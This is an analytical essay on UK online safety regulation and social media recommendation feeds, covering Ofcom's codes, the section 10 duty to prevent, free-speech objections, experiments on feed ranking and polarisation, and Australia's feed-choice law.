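In 2025 Ofcom proposed steps to stop illegal content "going viral" (WiredGov, *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime*). On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid before Parliament amendments to four Ofcom codes of practice and a new code on technology that looks for illegal content (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The amendments include action to remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. They can take effect only if neither House rejects them within 40 days.

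Ofcom blames the slow pace partly on the law. In written evidence that Smith quotes, it told peers that it must consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and give companies a chance to respond. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that without a code Ofcom has nothing to measure a company's conduct against, so it cannot enforce (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He added that Meta had sued Ofcom three times. The Joint Committee anticipated some of this in 2021, when it urged Ofcom to start on the codes at once so that they would be ready when the Bill became law. The first code arrived 17 months after the Bill became law.

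### The dispute over section 10

Collins thinks the main problem is how Ofcom interprets the Act. According to an uncorrected transcript, he told the Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that Ofcom had denied in its written evidence that companies had any proactive obligation to scan for illegal content and limit it. He disagreed, saying "the Act clearly says that there is a duty to prevent access". He said Parliament had not demanded perfection but had expected companies to look for illegal content themselves instead of waiting for complaints. He contrasted this with Canada's Safe Social Media Act, which expressly rules out a duty to scan.

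The Canadian comparison does not prove much, since one country's drafting is poor evidence of what another's Parliament meant. The wording of section 10 supports him more, because if the duty to prevent began only when somebody complained, it would add very little to the duty to take content down.

The government's 2022 reply also supports him. Ministers left several new communications offences off the priority list because they depend on what the user intended, which makes such posts hard for companies to identify proactively. That reason makes sense only if ministers expected companies to look for the offences on the list. In the same document, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wrote that platforms "will not be allowed to promote [illegal content] via algorithms".

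But the reading Collins attributes to Ofcom has some merit. Section 10 calls for proportionate measures in design or operation, and does not mention scanning. A company might reduce the risk without examining any posts, for instance by not recommending new accounts to strangers. Ofcom does not seem to object to scanning itself. The drafts laid 13 days after Collins spoke recommend that some services use technology to detect images of child sexual abuse that nobody has identified before. One can believe that the Act contains no general duty to scan and also that Ofcom may recommend scanning where the technology is good enough.

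Woods offered a less legal explanation, that Ofcom had concentrated on what the Act spelled out, such as takedown systems and age checks. She had expected it to go further without explicit instructions. The law does push Ofcom towards that focus because, as Smith points out, each measure in a code must be clear and detailed enough for companies to know what it involves. Such a measure is easier to write for an age check than for a ranking model.

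That October, Ofcom suggested to the peers stronger powers for dealing with services that defy it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety, proposed making it easier to block these services or cut off their income, and perhaps letting Ofcom order urgent action itself. These changes would help against a site that ignores the law but would do little about a large company that follows the codes and keeps its feed much as it was.

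Collins may have made a harder argument than he needs to, because the duty to prevent could apply to the design of a feed without requiring a company to scan every post. On that reading, if a feed recommends a post encouraging suicide to thousands of people, Ofcom can ask the company why the feed recommended it and what the company's own tests had shown about that risk, even if the company removed the post as soon as somebody reported it.

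## The objections and the evidence that bears on them

### Limiting reach without limiting speech

As Collins says, companies are free to host a post without recommending it. But Daphne Keller, a lawyer who worked for Google until 2015 and then moved to Stanford, doubts that a government may order them not to recommend it. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), she argued that such an order restricts the user's speech much as an order to delete the post would, and has to pass the same legal test.

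That is the position in American law. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable companies limit access to Playboy's channel, and wrote that the difference between burdening speech and banning it "is but a matter of degree". An appeal court later applied similar reasoning to websites, since discussing a candidate is of little use on a page that nobody reaches.

British law leaves more room to regulate amplification than US law does, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows proportionate restrictions on expression. Keller accepts that some courts outside the United States might tolerate a few wrongly demoted posts to prevent a greater harm. The European Union has regulated reach separately from publication since 2014, when its Court of Justice ruled that Google must leave some personal information out of certain search results even though websites may lawfully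 publish it. By the time Keller wrote, Google had assessed about 4 million web pages under that ruling. Some of the hard cases reached the courts only because Google fought them, and a social media company has little reason to fight for a post it would rather not carry.

Keller's practical objection applies in any country. If software can reliably recognise illegal posts, companies should delete them. If it can't, a duty to demote them will also catch lawful posts, whose authors may never find out. Suppose, for illustration, one post in 1,000 encourages self-harm, and a company's software finds 90% of those posts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million posts, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about eleven of every twelve posts it demotes are harmless. Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, described a real case to the Joint Committee on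 the Draft Online Safety Bill. She said Instagram's software looked for scars and took down photographs of young people who had recovered from self-harm.

Collins's emphasis on systems partly answers this objection. A regulator can measure how often a feed shows self-harm material by having people check a random sample of views, so it doesn't need software that judges every post correctly. But a company ordered to reduce that figure may well use software to judge posts. The objection is much weaker where a company can reduce the risk another way, such as no longer recommending strangers' accounts to children.

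On 21 October 2021, Collins asked four free-expression witnesses, including Carlo, about his idea that companies might stop amplifying harmful posts instead of removing them. Carlo objected that the state would be drawing up categories of lawful speech for foreign companies to suppress, which she called "semi-banned content". Matthew d'Ancona, an editor at Tortoise Media, thought it would set a precedent that "you can say it, but you cannot have it said again and again", and said people would get round it with screenshots. Richard Wilson, who teaches anthropology and law at the University of Connecticut, was more sympathetic. He thought governments could at least stop companies from moving harmful content up feeds to sell advertising, though he wanted the Bill to start with content already illegal.

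All four of these witnesses agreed with Collins that outsiders should be able to examine the algorithms, and Carlo accepted that companies are responsible for the environment they create. Barbora Bukovská, of the free-expression organisation Article 19, warned that access might not be enough. She said French officials had spent several months inside Facebook and "still had no idea what was happening".

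Collins then suggested a version of his argument that avoids semi-banned speech. After an outbreak of violence, a regulator could inspect a company's algorithms and might find that it had negligently promoted posts inciting the attackers. A civil court could then decide whether the company was liable. He called this "the Collins corollary to the Wilson doctrine", and Wilson found it plausible. This version answers Carlo's objection because it concerns incitement, which is already a crime. It would therefore not cover the lawful conspiracy theories that Collins wanted Ofcom to deal with in 2024. Bukovská added that someone would have to show clearly that the platform's conduct had caused the violence. She thought this more likely in Myanmar, where "Facebook is the internet", than in Britain, where people have other sources of information.

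Graham Smith objects on grounds of predictability. Under human rights law, people should be able to work out with reasonable certainty what a law requires of them. Smith extends this principle to users, because a company carrying out its duties under the Act may interfere with what they say. Users could not predict how a rule against promoting "harmful" posts would apply to them unless somebody defined harm quite narrowly.

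Smith also warns that the Act covers more than giant social media feeds. It applies to dating sites, fundraising pages, Wikipedia and forums run by volunteers, and rules designed for algorithmic social media are unlikely to suit them. This is a stronger objection to the Act than to Collins's argument, since a gardening forum that lists posts by date promotes very little. But limiting the duties to services that recommend posts would require a definition of those services, which is hard to write. A minister has said that Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s will cover services where users interact and post, "alongside having an algorithm". The Culture Secretary has since suggested that this might include online marketplaces with messaging.

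American companies can also argue that a feed is their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a company's choices when it compiles other people's posts into a feed, though it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. That August, a federal appeal court used this reasoning against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The court held that Section 230 does not protect recommendations that are TikTok's own speech, because it covers only what other people say. A different appeal court disagreed in February 2025 and held that Section 230 barred a claim over Facebook's recommendations. The *Anderson* reasoning supports Collins in one respect, since it treats promotion as something the company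 does, and it helps bereaved families sue. But by treating the feed as protected speech, it also makes it harder for an American regulator to intervene.

### What changing a feed does to people

Several experiments have tested whether changing a feed affects its users. Researchers have found it much easier to change what people see than to change their beliefs. Most of the experiments measure political attitudes, which are easier to survey than harm to one vulnerable person.

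*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers gave time-ordered feeds for three months to a random share of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. The people given these feeds spent much less time on both services. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, which fits Frances Haugen's complaint about ranking, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

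Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* calls this a landmark study, and it was strong evidence against the idea that ranking drives polarisation. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions change, two related experiments also failed to reduce polarisation. In one, researchers showed people less from like-minded sources, and in the other, they showed people fewer reshared posts.

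However, Facebook's emergency ranking changes were in force for part of the study. Bagchi and colleagues showed in 2024 that these changes had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. This undermines the finding about untrustworthy sources and supports Collins's view that a company's settings decide much of what people see. The result on attitudes is harder to dismiss, though a comparison with Facebook's usual settings might have come out differently.

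A later experiment on X did find an effect on opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia, 2026) to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the time-ordered one, so the researchers could test switching in both directions.

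Gauthier and colleagues reported that people who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching away from the ranked feed had little effect.

The explanation seems to be the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. They also found that people with the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was gone. This might also explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect. They only switched the ranking off, and by then Facebook may have been influencing participants' choice of friends and pages for years.

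Even on X, where opinions on current issues moved, the University of St.Gallen reports no effect on which party people said they supported. A shift towards Republican priorities is also not the kind of injury Collins describes. If anything, it strengthens Carlo's objection, because a regulator that tried to correct it would be taking sides in party politics.

Switching a whole ranking on or off changes many things at once, but Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of certain posts. Over ten days of the 2024 election campaign, they used a browser extension to raise or lower posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), moving such posts up increased people's dislike of the other side,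 and moving them down reduced it. The difference was small, about two points on a 100-point scale, but the experiment was short and the extension altered only the order of posts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used the same method on Facebook, X and Reddit to test five alternative rankings, four of them meant to reduce polarisation. Of the ten main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, three changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences of the platform and active time spent there. The other seven, which included mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence, did not. According to the paper's subtitle, the rankings reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". That makes it harder for a company to argue that a less divisive feed would drive users away, but the result on mental health does not support Collins.

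None of these experiments tests what happened to Molly Russell. No researcher could ethically give teenagers a feed full of self-harm material, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a ranked feed raised the distress of 1% of its users by 30 points on a 100-point scale and didn't affect anyone else. The average would rise by 0.3 points. In an experiment with 2,500 people on each feed and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 25 points, any difference below about 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers would find no effect, even though 25 people had become much more distressed.

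The example is a reason to be cautious about null results, but it is not evidence that such people exist. For that evidence, Collins has to rely on inquests and companies' own documents. These can show that a feed recommended harmful material to someone, but they seldom show how that person would have fared without it.

The evidence on violence has a similar gap. Wilson told Collins's committee that research by Müller and Schwarz had found Facebook's algorithm ranking anti-immigrant posts higher in German feeds. But their study compared attacks on refugees in places with more and less Facebook use. That is evidence about social media as a whole, and does not separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of what people posted and shared.

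### Regulators or choice for users

Some critics accept that feeds can do harm but would rather give users more control than give a regulator more power. Bukovská told Collins's committee that the government's draft Bill would patch the companies' procedures without reducing their dominance. People stay on services they dislike, she said, because they cannot take their friends and posts with them. She wanted to let people connect across rival services and to make large companies open their platforms to competing moderators. Someone could then keep a Facebook account and have another company decide what to filter out. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, has also argued for more user control and competition, and in May 2025 it published a 41-point plan for changing the Act.

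Keller, too, prefers laws on privacy and competition. Such laws might let people stop a service from using what they clicked on late at night, or ask it for less political sniping and more poetry. She thinks clicks often reflect impulse, and people would choose differently if they could consult their "better selves". But she concedes they could still choose harmful material. A depressed teenager who keeps opening posts about self-harm is unlikely to ask for fewer of them in the settings.

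In *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Johnson and Kertai (2026) argued that broad restrictions on personalised recommendations would undermine the many useful things recommendations do. They favoured user controls, transparency and independent research. Their argument has some support. Time-ordered feeds showed people more from untrustworthy sources in 2020, at least compared with Facebook's emergency settings. Keller points out that such feeds also prevent a company from demoting posts that almost break its rules. But Collins has never asked for a ban on personalisation, and he defended it in the 2024 debate on filter bubbles.

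Australia is trying both regulation and choice. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the Digital Duty of Care Act passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23, then the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, and became law on 25 November 2026. Companies must reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm and can face fines of up to 5% of their worldwide turnover. The Act also allows the communications minister to make social media companies offer a choice of feed.

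The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) had set out how this would work. Companies would notify new and existing users and ask whether their default feed should show personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. The second option is close to the service Collins described in 2022, to which much of his argument would not apply. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher quoted in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), welcomed the idea as a protection against misleading health claims.

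The choice may change less than it seems to. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) notes that it determines which accounts' posts appear but not their order, so a company could still put the angriest posts first. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, the computer scientist Dali Kaafar called an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea", because the company would still profile people who used it. The experiment on X also suggests that existing users would return to lists of accounts that the ranking had helped them choose, so the option might do more for people who are just joining.

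The free-speech objection also came up in Australia. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it, and the US ambassador said its vague definition of harm would push companies to censor lawful speech. These are reasonable worries about the duty of care, but they have little bearing on letting users choose their feed, because a stranger's post disappears only if the user has asked not to see strangers' posts.

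Letting users choose their feed would also do little in an emergency, when a false story spreads among people who are happy with their settings. In the summer of 2024, false claims about the man who had killed three girls in Southport helped set off riots in several English towns and cities. After examining the part recommendation systems had played, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) that the Online Safety Act does not address the amplification of legal but harmful content. It also found that the Act would have made little difference to the spread of such claims even if it had been fully in force. The committee wanted companies to demote posts that fact-checkers had found misleading. In its reply, the government offered no new duty of this kind and said that Ofcom was best placed to decide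 whether to investigate how algorithms amplify harmful content.

Demotion can reduce reach. In a Facebook experiment that Keller cites, posts that fact-checkers had rated false lost 80% of their views on average. But demoted posts are the semi-banned speech that Carlo objected to, and fact-checkers make mistakes. She reminded Collins's committee that social media companies had once banned the suggestion that Covid might have leaked from a laboratory, while a newspaper could print an interview with a former head of MI6 who thought a leak was plausible.

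Keller describes an alternative, which she calls a circuit breaker, that would slow any post spreading faster than a set rate, regardless of its content. It could have slowed the Southport rumours before anyone had checked them, but it would also have slowed the video of George Floyd's death. A company could lift the limit once someone had reviewed the post, but the reviewer would then be deciding which posts deserved a large audience.
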